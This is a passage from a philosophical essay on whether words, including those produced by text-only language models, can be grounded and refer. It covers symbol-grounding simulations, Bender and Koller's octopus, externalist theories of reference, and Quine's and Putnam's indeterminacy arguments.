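These low figures depend on several simplifications. The researchers kept only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech, so if "bank" was first defined as a place for money, they ignored river banks. They also treated each definition as an unordered list of words, which leaves out how "not" changes the meaning of "small" in "not small". Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning*, try to improve on this by translating definitions into a notation that gives different senses different labels. They still use the first meaning when the dictionary's senses don't match the notation's.

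A more serious limitation for Ann and Ben is that a definition good enough for a dictionary can still pick out the wrong things. Anyone who learned "swan" from the toy dictionary would call a pelican on a lake a swan. The calculation counts a word as learned once the learner knows every word in its definition, even if the learner then applies it to the wrong things. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues acknowledge that definitions are only approximate and that a small base would be enough in principle, though not necessarily in practice.

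Between 51% and 84% of the words in the smallest bases come from the Core, a dense network of words linked by their definitions that makes up most of each Kernel. People learn Core words younger and use them more often than words outside the Kernel, as we would expect of a foundation, but Core words are on average no more concrete. The other words in the bases are more concrete, so the bases are a mix rather than simply the words that are easiest to point at. The graph shows that a learner must know some words by means other than definition, but it doesn't show that the means must be perception. Someone who thinks a word's meaning is its role in inference would deny that perception is required. On that theory, a learner might come to understand a whole circle of definitions at once by learning how its words relate to each other and to many more.

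### Foragers that learn by trial or by listening

If people can learn most words from definitions, being told should take much less effort than finding out for oneself. In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, Cangelosi and Harnad (2001) tested this in a simulated world of mushrooms. They call learning by trial "toil" and learning from others' words "theft".

The foragers were small neural networks that moved around a grid of 400 squares containing 40 mushrooms. They had to eat mushrooms with black spots and mark the location of those with dark stalks. When a mushroom had both features, they also had to return to its location later. Three other features were irrelevant. Each population had 100 foragers, and the 20 most successful produced the next generation.

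For 200 generations all the foragers learned to eat and mark, and to make the calls EAT and MARK, by acting on what they saw and having their errors corrected. Cangelosi and Harnad then gave them a second stage of life to learn when to return. In this stage the toilers still saw the mushrooms' features, while the thieves heard another forager's calls instead. Over ten runs, the best thieves correctly returned to an average of 54.7 mushrooms and the best toilers to 44.1. When the researchers put 50 thieves and 50 toilers in one population, the toilers disappeared in fewer than ten generations.

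The thieves had help beyond the calls, since they received the same correction as the toilers after a wrong action. Their task was also simpler, because the calls already separated the two relevant features from the three irrelevant ones. The foragers called out by instinct whenever they approached a mushroom, and had no reason to deceive. In unpublished student simulations that Cangelosi and Harnad mention, where mushrooms were scarce and a caller risked losing its find, the toilers won and the foragers stayed silent.

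The simulation supports Harnad's view that words let a learner extend a base learned outside language with little effort. It doesn't test whether that base is necessary, because every forager first learned to eat and mark by trial and error. Testing that would require foragers that had only ever heard calls.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020) discuss that kind of learner in *Climbing towards NLU*. The dispute began with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, according to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, and Bender and Koller wrote their paper to set out the sceptical side.

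They define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, which in conversation is what the speaker intends to get across. They write the relation as *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which the expression *e* can convey the intent *i*. Understanding someone means working out *i* from *e*. Their next premise is that a language model trained only to predict text receives expressions but not the intents that go with them. Their last is that nobody can learn how two sets are related from examples of only one. They conclude that such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

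Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He has never seen the islands and knows no English, but over time he gets very good at predicting what one speaker will reply to the other. One day he cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. He handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, he can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages have drawn that reply before. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help, because he doesn't know what any of her words refer to.

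The story contains both a claim about meaning and a prediction about behaviour, and later language models have weakened the prediction. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, the bear question, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2024, Millière and Buckner reported in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that judges had taken GPT-4 for a human at least 30% of the time in a version of the Turing test. Bender and Koller had argued that an octopus without meaning would need to memorise infinitely many replies, since people always have new things to say. Millière and Buckner answer that language models can also combine patterns from their training into new replies. But a good answer about sticks would not refute the claim about meaning, which concerns what the words refer to for the octopus, not how useful they are to the islander.

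Critics have attacked different premises of that claim. Piantadosi and Hill reject its definition of meaning, arguing that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Bender and Koller had already argued that similarity between words is only a weak reflection of meaning. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, the philosopher Anders Søgaard argues that text-trained models can achieve even reference under certain conditions, though it is harder for them. Others hold that the octopus could inherit reference from the islanders whose words he adopts.

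The premise that text contains only expressions is also open to question. Bender and Koller say that a model trained on programs written in Java could not learn to run them, because it never sees what a program does. Colleagues pointed out that programmers often include tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller grant that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It isn't obvious why that would be necessary, since a model predicting the next word of a test will do better if it can work out the program's output.

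The octopus also never has the kind of exchange that Ann and Ben have. He listens, then pretends to be somebody who already understands. He never asks what a rope is or is told that he has used "rope" wrongly. Bender and Koller would presumably regard an answer to such a question as more text. Yet they also say that records of conversations marked for success contain more than form, since they carry a signal about which uses of an expression worked. Ben's "no, that's a pelican" is such a signal, although it doesn't let an octopus see the pelican.

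### Two speakers and a common cause

The philosopher Donald Davidson had a different reason for thinking that words need a connection to the world. Harnad's learner could in principle build a base alone, by tasting mushrooms, but Davidson thought that a solitary person could not mean anything. Montminy describes Davidson's example of a Robinson Crusoe who has always lived alone. According to Davidson, this Crusoe has neither language nor thoughts, because nothing determines what he is reacting to in the world.

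Suppose Ann looks at the pond and says "swan". The bird, the light bouncing off it, the image in her eye and the signals in her brain all helped cause her to speak, and her reaction alone doesn't determine which of these her word is about. If Ben stands beside her and reacts in the same way, the light reaching his eyes is different, but both chains of causes lead back to the same bird. Each can also see that the other is reacting to it. Davidson called this arrangement of two speakers and a shared world *triangulation*. James's *Triangulating Triangulation* quotes a passage in which Davidson compares it to learning by pointing, except that nobody has a ready-made meaning to pass on, and the joint reaction itself "bestows a content on language".

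Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, separates two steps in Davidson's reasoning. The first is that what causes people to say simple things such as "There is a cow" helps determine what they mean. The second is that triangulation settles which of these causes count. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, notes that Davidson also used triangulation to argue that only someone who communicates with another speaker can have the concept of objective truth. The argument about causes matters more for a word's reference.

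Studies of children lend some support to this picture. In research that Bender and Koller cite, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a name when the speaker was attending to the same object as they were, but not when someone said it from behind a screen. This is evidence about how children learn, and Davidson makes the stronger claim that no language could have content in any other way.

Even where triangulation works, two speakers' words may not apply to the same things. The mute swans at the park pond can be the common cause of Ann's word and Ben's while Ann's word still covers pelicans and Ben's does not.

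### Does anyone need to point during the conversation?

None of these arguments implies that Ann and Ben must have a bird in front of them when they talk. Harnad's zebra example suggests that if both of them learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience, one can teach the other "zebra" by telephone. His position therefore agrees with the view that people with enough experience in common can come to mean the same things by talking alone.

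Two speakers need to point at the world when they differ over all the words they could use to correct a misunderstanding. Suppose Ann and Ben have only the toy dictionary, and Ann uses "water" for any liquid. She knows more words than the minimum, so Ben can correct her using "lake" and "pond". But suppose she also counts bats as birds and bat fur as feathers. When Ben tells her that a bird is anything with feathers, she agrees, and when he tells her that a feather is what is on a bird, she agrees again. Each word is defined by the other, so nothing they say using these definitions will reveal the difference. A real language has many more words that could reveal it, such as "egg" or "fur", but if the speakers differ over those too, they will eventually have to point at a bat.

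The arguments also don't establish how a speaker must have acquired the base. Harnad allows that some of people's detectors may be inborn. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, check separately how accurately a system's symbols match their intended meanings and where the mechanisms behind those symbols came from. A system whose builders copied the mechanisms from another model could be accurate without having learned anything itself. So the dictionary argument requires a speaker to have some words whose meanings don't come from definitions, but it doesn't require the speaker to have learned them through personal experience, as people usually do.

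Harnad insists that the base be in the speaker's own head. He accepts that a text-only model can teach a person what a zebra is, as a dictionary can, because the reader supplies the experience. But he calls the model's own words "parasitic" on the experience of the people who wrote its training text. If he is right, Ann could learn to recognise swans from a text-only system that did not itself refer to swans.

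### What one can show a text-only system

Such a system does have direct access to one part of the world, which is text. Ben can't show it a swan, but he can show it the word "swan", a comma, a question or a sentence that repeats itself. If he writes "the third word of this message", the third word is there in the input. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* argues that even a program that only shuffles symbols has to identify each symbol and its position, and calls this a minimal semantic content. Bender and Koller's premise that the system never receives the other half of the relation seems false for words about text, since the things those words refer to are in the data.

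Language models have less direct access to spelling than it seems, because they receive text in pieces rather than as letters. Millière and Buckner explain that GPT-4 receives the word "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 receives the number 940 as one piece but splits 941 into "9" and "41", which helps explain why such models can have trouble with arithmetic on long numbers. A model that correctly states how many letters "metaphysics" has may have learned its spelling from other text, much as Ann might know the number of bones in a swan's neck without having counted them.

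Ben could still use text to teach a fair number of words by example, including "word", "sentence", "repeat", "before", "same" and the words for small numbers. He could perhaps explain "large" and "small" with long and short passages. In the toy dictionary, that would break one circle of definitions and give the system two of the ten words. The system still could not learn the words in the circles that contain "bird" and "water", so it could not learn "swan".

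## The case that a word's reference comes from its community and history

A text-only system that cannot learn which birds are swans might still refer to swans when it uses the word. People often refer to things they could not recognise. Someone who has read a single sentence about tungsten can ask what it costs, and the question is about tungsten. The philosophical view behind this, *externalism*, is that what a speaker's word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as how other people use the word and what they first applied it to. If externalism is right, not every speaker needs the base that Harnad demands, and it may be enough that somebody in the community has it.

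### Names, liquids and trees

Kripke worked out the view for names in *Naming and Necessity*, a book based on lectures he gave in 1970. In his picture, somebody names a person or thing, and other people learn the name from those who were there and pass it on. A later speaker's use of the name refers to the original bearer because a chain of uses leads back to that bearer, whatever the speaker believes.

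Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one sentence, that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. When Luke repeats it to a friend, he is wrong about Peano. If his "Peano" referred to whoever fitted his belief, it would refer to Gödel, and Luke would be right. Luke would still be referring to Peano even if Peano's contemporaries had called him something else and the name "Peano" had come later.

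Putnam made a similar case for general words. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid called "water" is not H2O, and considered speakers on both planets before anyone knew any chemistry. They believe the same things about what they call "water" and draw the same inferences, yet Putnam holds that their words already refer to different liquids. Mandelkern and Linzen support this by pointing out that people on Earth can truly say there is no water on Twin Earth. The case is awkward for Piantadosi and Hill's claim that the right relations among concepts determine reference, because speakers on the two planets have concepts related in the same way but refer to different liquids. To avoid the problem, Piantadosi and Hill would have to count links to the liquid itself among the relations.

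Putnam's other example is that many people who know the words "elm" and "beech" can't tell the trees apart. If one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", the remark is false. It would be true if that person's "beech" covered both kinds of tree. Putnam explains this by saying that ordinary speakers *defer* to experts on trees, using "beech" for whatever the experts use it for.

### A patient with arthritis in his thigh

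The philosopher Tyler Burge extended the argument in 1979 to speakers who misunderstand a word. In his example, a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it there. The man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge concludes that the man had a false belief about arthritis all along, not a true belief about some broader ailment that only he called "arthritis". Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and the same experiences, in a community where doctors also use the word for certain ailments outside the joints, so he could say the same sentence and be right.

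In the pelican case, Ann may be in the patient's position. Suppose she means to use "swan" as an ordinary English word and would accept correction from a bird book. Then her "swan" never included pelicans, and her letter about a swan with a pouch was false. She and Ben were in semantic alignment before either of them noticed a problem, and their conversation corrected one of her beliefs. In Noble and colleagues' model, the same conversation would count as a change in the meaning of "swan". The 64 possible extensions that Ann had to narrow down would be 64 guesses about the one extension her word had from the start.

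This makes semantic alignment easier to reach but less useful, because Ben still needs to know which bird Ann saw. Kripke later distinguished what a word refers to from what a speaker is using it to talk about. By that distinction, Ann's word referred to swans while she was talking about a pelican. Two people can therefore use words with the same reference, by the externalist account, and still misunderstand each other's letters.

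Somebody also has to apply a word without deferring to anyone else, as botanists do with "elm". If Ann used "swan" for whatever Ben called a swan, Ben used it for whatever Ann called a swan, and nobody else used the word, it would refer to nothing in particular. So externalism still requires a base outside language, but most speakers can rely on somebody else's.

### Text with a history

Suppose ants crawling over sand leave a trail that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail is not about Peano, although it looks just like Luke's message. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, who take the ants from Putnam, Luke's message is about Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Luke's own experience and knowledge don't seem to explain the difference, since he has never met Peano and the one thing he has heard about him is untrue.

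A model trained on the sentence that Luke read has received the same words with the same history. Bender and Koller objected that a model receives only the form of language, which doesn't determine what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen agree, but they think a model's words could still refer, because a word's history can determine its referent even if the user doesn't know that history. Luke, for example, would trace the name to the wrong man. On their view, reference depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community. They think today's models seem closer to Luke than to the ants, because they converse in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have settled this. They also leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything, and consider only the words it produces.

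Mandelkern and Linzen's last example is Izzy, a man who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends his replies. He learns to use it well and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that he has joined the community and that his "Peano" refers to Peano. If so, a lack of sight and touch does not by itself prevent reference. But Izzy presumably wants to get out and intends his message to say so, whereas many people who deny that a language model's words refer do so because they think it has no intentions.

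The appeal to history also faces an objection that doesn't depend on language models. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not generally ground its reference. The argument draws on work about contrastive explanation, which deals with why one thing happened rather than another. The address on a letter explains why it reached Ben rather than his neighbour, but the letter would have reached nobody without a postal service. Similarly, the liquid in Earth's lakes may explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than to some other liquid, but not why the word refers to anything at all.

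The philosopher Gareth Evans raised an older objection. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood the existing usage, which he meant to follow, and applied the name to the island. The name now refers to the island, even though the chain of uses leads back to the mainland. So a chain of uses does not always determine what a name refers to, even when every speaker in it means to follow earlier usage. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, nonetheless defends Kripke's approach for the names and kind terms that language models produce.

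### Photocopies and a name nobody had used

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a model's words could refer to things even if the model is not a member of the community. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody intended to make it. They call this *derivative* reference, because the copied name refers only through its causal connection to a name that a person wrote.

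Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before, which a photocopier can't do. To explain these, Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that copies single words at random from a body of text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet. But if it prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string as a whole has no meaning, because the words came together by accident. A slightly better program takes an existing sentence and replaces the name in it with another. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the new sentence is false, so it must be meaningful. It has meaning because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think that modern models preserve something broader, which they call intelligibility. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

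This account has trouble with newly coined names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for that person and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet for the third estate, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had used it for him before, it can't have inherited that reference from the training text.

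Human intentions might enter at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who give feedback in training, the model's builders, the user and the reader, and find a difficulty with each. They expect that a model trained without human feedback could do the task nearly as well. Two teams could build the same model for different purposes, only one of which involves talking to people. A random generator could produce the prompt, so that no user intended anything. And a reader could interpret letters made by the wind just as easily. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives more support to the builders' role. It denies that a model's names are connected to human chains of communication but holds that the model's outputs can still be true or false, and its subtitle mentions "design intention".

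Lederman and Mahowald take seriously the possibility that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. On that view, the skilful use of a new name is evidence of intentions. Someone who thinks intentions require consciousness will be less persuaded by this evidence.

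It is also not obvious that the name refers to Robespierre, because the description doesn't clearly single out one man. Two other members of the Committee, Saint-Just and Couthon, went to the guillotine with him, and the most famous pamphlet for the third estate was by Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. If the name does refer to Robespierre, something other than the description must make it do so, and an intention is an obvious candidate.

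### Whether somebody has to mean it

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have no meaning unless they come from something with suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Their case for the first claim begins with ambiguous words. Sita sees a bat, the piece of sports equipment, in a window. She mistakes it for the animal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she has still said something false, so what "bat" meant must have depended on what she intended.

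They then extend the point to all words. A sound or mark has no meaning by itself and could belong to any number of possible languages. Even in actual ones, "there is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. The speaker's intention has to settle which conventions apply, but it can't give the words a meaning without conventions. Someone in Toronto who knows that nobody there will think of a car can't mean one just by deciding to.

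Such intentions need not be conscious. On their account, Sita has such an intention if a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". They argue that a model has nothing comparable. It receives pieces of text that often aren't words, it represents "bat" with the same vector whichever thing the word stands for, and its training rewards it only for predicting the next piece. The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in it indicates whether its numbers stand for words.

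Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model's words could inherit their reference through its contact with a community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Kripke also required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, contact with earlier users does not make it refer to the emperor. So deferring to others takes an intention. A general intention to speak like everyone else would not be enough either, because it would leave open whether a sentence with the word "bat" was about the animal or the club.

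Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's 2021 proposal that when a model uses a name, it refers to the main source of the information it associates with that name. On that proposal, if the main source of the information about "Muhammad" were a famous boxer, a bank's chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. They think that models' outputs only seem meaningful because readers treat them as if a competent speaker had written them. Readers can still learn from these outputs, as they could from an ant trail that happened to spell out something true.

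Naming an aardvark "Napoleon" shows that an intention to use a name differently can break the chain. It doesn't establish Kripke's stronger claim that every link needs an intention to keep the reference the same. A model that has picked up "Napoleon" from history books has not reassigned the name to something else. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some minimal intention may be necessary, like the unreflective one a child has when repeating a new word, and they leave open whether models can have it.

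The case against models having intentions also has a weakness. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, starts with the same vector for every "bat" but changes it at each layer based on the surrounding words. By the time it predicts the next word, its internal state can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these states distinguish two patterns of words, not an animal and a piece of wood. They would then have to show that the states represent only words, and the fact that every "bat" starts with the same vector doesn't show that.

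Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reply to Lederman and Mahowald also seems too quick. They imagine a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on text in that language could learn the same numbers as one trained on English, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. But speakers of the imagined language would understand both the training text and the model's output. The two cases differ only in what the text means, and a photocopier would also make the same marks in both. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, so they need another reason to deny that the model's output does.

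### What a model's internal states are for

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière propose two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world and not just a pattern in text, in the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in February 2026. The state must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long chain of causes. It must also have acquired the function of carrying that information, because evolution, learning or training preserved it for doing so.

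Text can satisfy the first condition because the people who produce it perceive and act in the world. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on *fine-tuning*, the further training that makes a model's answers more helpful or accurate. If a model says that swans have pouches and the trainers mark this as wrong, training will favour internal states that help it give true answers about swans, and whether those answers are true depends on the birds. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Networks trained only to predict moves in a board game can develop internal states that encode the position on the board and affect their predictions. Adding a camera would not be enough by itself, since a system that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels.

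This account avoids the argument over intentions, because a state can have a function without anyone intending anything. But the trainers reward answers they believe, which aren't always true. If they all thought that pelicans were swans, training would favour a state that responded to both. That state might represent swans and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent large white water birds, and the two conditions don't obviously settle which.

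The importance of fine-tuning is also disputed. Lederman and Mahowald, responding to the 2023 preprint, object that models without human feedback already produce text that seems equally meaningful. Søgaard, in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, likewise attributes both referential and inferential semantics to plain language models as well as to chatbots trained on feedback. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) rejects both views. It describes models as confined to a "quoted environment", where they can relate sentences to other sentences but never check a sentence against the world.

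Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's states might represent real features of the world without matching human concepts. A text-only system's "swan" would then be connected to the world, but Ben and the system might still not mean the same thing by it.

### Whether words refer at all

In *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Baggio and Murphy are *internalists*, who explain meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds. They follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson in holding that people, not words, refer to things. A reader sees exactly the same marks in Luke's message and the ants' trail, but treats them differently because he or she assumes that Luke meant something.

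They also argue that externalism fits only a narrow range of words, chiefly names and terms for natural kinds. "Democracy" has a history of use, but it isn't clear what object that history would lead back to. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and a language model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense. They think the notion of a speech community is too imprecise to determine what words refer to. In their view, people understand one another because their private mental languages overlap enough. On this view, contrary to the externalist's verdict, Ann and Ben did mean different things by "swan", and their conversation increased the overlap.

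Baggio and Murphy ask whether a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences would be of any philosophical interest, even if it were as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They think the answer is obvious. But externalists can agree that the model's words would refer to nothing, because the trails have no history of use. They would add that two models with identical internal numbers could differ in whether their words refer, much as speakers on the two Earths differ in what their words refer to.

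Baggio and Murphy recognise a problem with denying that a model's words refer at all. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to nobody, it is hard to say that the biography contains errors. They suggest that the text can be *about* Peano, in the sense that it has the same subject matter as it would if a person had written it, without the model or its words referring to him. Readers can then check the text for errors, but the standard they use comes from human speakers.

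Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, treats reference as a *referential profile* that a speaker can have in part, rather than a single link that a speaker either has or lacks. The profile includes memories and feelings, along with the ability to tell a thing from others, draw inferences about it, recognise it under another description and accept corrections. People know that others refer to Paris by seeing them do such things, not by inspecting their thoughts. A resident of Paris has more of the profile than someone who has only read about the city. A model has no memories of Paris, but it may be able to tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas and use the right facts about each. Rhee calls whatever reference it has derivative, because it comes from the traces of human practice in text.

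The proposal allows for differences of degree that a yes-or-no question leaves out. In the pelican case, Ann can draw many of the usual inferences about swans and accept a correction, but she can't tell a swan from a pelican. The proposal doesn't establish which birds her word covers, though. Early speakers on Earth and Twin Earth have the same abilities and associations with "water" but, if Putnam is right, refer to different liquids. Rhee accepts the externalist account of how words stay connected to their referents and offers the profile as an addition.

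### A speaker who defers to nobody

Externalism is least useful when a speaker isn't trying to use the public word. Suppose Ann has kept a bird diary since childhood in which "swan" means any large white water bird. She knows that other people use the word differently and doesn't care, so her "swan" has a different extension from Ben's. He can't correct her with a bird book, because she doesn't think the book is about her word. Externalists can explain why the two uses differ, but not how she and Ben could come to mean the same thing. Ben would still need definitions, contrasts and examples to learn her use or persuade her to change it.

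If Ann is willing, she might align her word with Ben's by talking alone, in one sentence: "From now on I'll use 'swan' for whatever ornithologists call swans." Her word would then have the same extension as Ben's, though she had learned nothing new about birds and might still call a pelican a swan. This method works only because there are ornithologists and Ann uses "ornithologist" as other people do. Two people with private vocabularies and no wider community could not use it.

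Most speakers fall somewhere between the stubborn diarist and Burge's compliant patient. Ann might defer to zoologists about pelicans but not about black swans. Her reaction to a correction also doesn't prove what she intended earlier. When the patient accepts the doctor's correction, he may always have meant to follow medical usage, or he may be deciding to follow it from now on. His word's referent changes only in the second case, but the conversation could be the same in both.

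Deference can also lead two people to different referents. An English person and an American who talk about robins may both accept correction from a field guide, but the English guide will show a small bird related to the flycatchers, and the American one a larger bird that is a kind of thrush, so neither speaker is mistaken. They will refer to the same bird only if one adopts the other's usage or they find new terms, such as "American robin". A text-only system trained on both countries' books inherits both uses. Mandelkern and Linzen grant that much of what a model's words refer to may be indeterminate because the model belongs to many communities at once, although they think the same is true of people to a lesser degree.

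## The case that neither words nor pointing settles reference

Pointing can be misunderstood, just as words can, and some philosophers have argued that nothing speakers say or do rules out every misunderstanding. This matters because pointing seemed to solve the problem of circular definitions. Deferring to experts also works only if some expert can apply "swan" to birds without deferring to anybody, and the obvious way to teach that skill is to point at swans.

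### Two nuts

Suppose a teacher points to two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'." Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, accepts this as an exact definition of the number but observes that the learner may think "two" names that particular group of nuts. Similarly, a learner could take a person's name for the name of a colour or even of a point of the compass. He concludes that a definition by pointing "can be variously interpreted in every case".

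The teacher could say "This number is called 'two'" instead, which helps a learner who understands "number". Other learners will need that word explained, probably in more words. Concentrating on the right feature doesn't help the teacher either. A speaker can trace the outline of a plate while saying "circle", and a hearer can follow the outline with the same feelings as the speaker, yet go on to use "circle" for something else.

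Wittgenstein rejects the claim that there is no last definition, comparing it to the claim that a road has no last house because somebody could always build another. How a learner goes on to use a word shows how they understood its definition. Pointing works when the learner already knows what sort of word to expect. For example, a chess player who sees an unfamiliar set needs only to be told "this is the king".

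Ann and Ben are in the chess player's position because both already know that "swan" is a word for a kind of bird. When Ben points at a pelican and shakes his head, Ann is unlikely to think he is ruling out a colour or a number. Wittgenstein's observation is a problem for the view that pointing is the foundation of language, but it is much less of a problem for speakers who already share most of a language.

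### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

In *Word and Object*, the American philosopher Quine (1960) described a misunderstanding that further pointing could not correct. A linguist is studying an unknown language whose speakers say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. Whenever the linguist sees a rabbit and asks "Gavagai?", the speakers agree, so the linguist translates the word as "rabbit".

Quine points out that the evidence fits other translations equally well. "Gavagai" might apply to undetached rabbit parts, or to rabbit stages, which are brief segments of a rabbit's life. It might also name the single scattered object made up of all rabbits. Anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of one, a stage of one and a portion of the scattered object. Ann and Ben can use pointing to separate swans from pelicans because they can find a pelican with no swan nearby, but they will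 never find a swan without swan parts.

The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear, then to its tail, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" An ear and a tail are different parts, so a "yes" would suggest that the word applies to whole rabbits, but only if the linguist has already translated "the same as" correctly. If his phrase actually means "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker who uses "gavagai" for rabbit parts would also say "yes". Quine says that the words for sameness, number and the like form one interdependent apparatus, so the linguist can't establish the meaning of any of them separately.

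Ben could misread Ann's English by taking her "swan" to mean "undetached swan part" and her "same" to mean "part of the same animal as". But black swans have white flight feathers, and such a feather is a white swan part. On his reading, Ann should therefore say "there's a white swan" when she sees a black one. To explain why she doesn't, he also has to take her "white" to mean "part of a white animal". It isn't obvious that he could reinterpret a whole language this way without contradicting something she says.

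### Swapping the referents of every word

Putnam's *permutation* argument gives a recipe for making all the changes at once.

Start with an interpretation *I*, which assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each general word. To a word for a relation, such as "chases", it assigns a set of ordered pairs. Now let π be a permutation of the objects, meaning any rule that sends each object to exactly one object, never sends two objects to the same one and leaves no object out. The new interpretation *I*^π replaces every object by its counterpart under π:

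- a name *c* now stands for π(*I*(*c*));
- a general word *F* now applies to π(*x*) exactly when it applied to *x* before;
- a relation word *R* now holds between π(*x*) and π(*y*) exactly when it held between *x* and *y* before.

The theorem is that every sentence of the language has the same truth value under *I*^π as under *I*. For a simple sentence such as "*c* is *F*", this follows from the rules, since π is applied both to what the name refers to and to the things the general word is true of. "Not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they connect, so they can't introduce a difference. "Every" and "some" can't either, because π leaves no object out and the language is still about the same objects.

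Suppose, for example, that the world contains only a swan called Odette and a pelican called Percy, and the swan is chasing the pelican. Let π swap the two birds.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Odette" | the swan | the pelican |
| "Percy" | the pelican | the swan |
| "is a swan" | applies to the swan | applies to the pelican |
| "has a pouch" | applies to the pelican | applies to the swan |
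| "chases" | holds from the swan to the pelican | holds from the pelican to the swan |

Every expression in the table has a new referent or extension, but the sentences built from them are true or false exactly as before.

| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Odette is a swan | True | True |
| Percy is a swan | False | False |
| Odette chases Percy | True | True |
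| Percy chases Odette | False | False |
| Some swan has a pouch | False | False |
| Everything is a swan or has a pouch | True | True |

After the swap, for instance, "Odette chases Percy" is about the pelican and the swan, in that order, and "chases" now holds of them in that order. The swap also changes the meaning of "has a pouch", so it is no objection that the swan has no pouch in the ordinary English sense.

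Ten objects have 3,628,800 permutations, and all but one of them move at least some of the objects. The method works however irregular the relations among the objects are, because the extensions move along with the objects. (A symmetry, which leaves the stated relations themselves unchanged, is much harder to find.) So Ben can't exclude the swapped interpretation by telling Ann more, because each new sentence he adds will also be true on it.

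### Cats and cherries

One might object that a word's meaning also covers situations that never arise. Perhaps "cat" and its replacement agree only about how things happen to be. Putnam anticipated this with an example that Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, set out. He introduces two invented words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", whose referents depend on the situation:

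- if some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are trees;
- if some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, cats\* are cats and mats\* are mats;
- if no cat is on a mat, Putnam chooses referents that make "a cat\* is on a mat\*" false.

"A cat\* is on a mat\*" is therefore true in exactly the same possible situations as "a cat is on a mat". But in the actual world, where there are cats on mats and cherries on trees, "cat\*" refers to cherries. Putnam also proved that such reinterpretations are generally possible.

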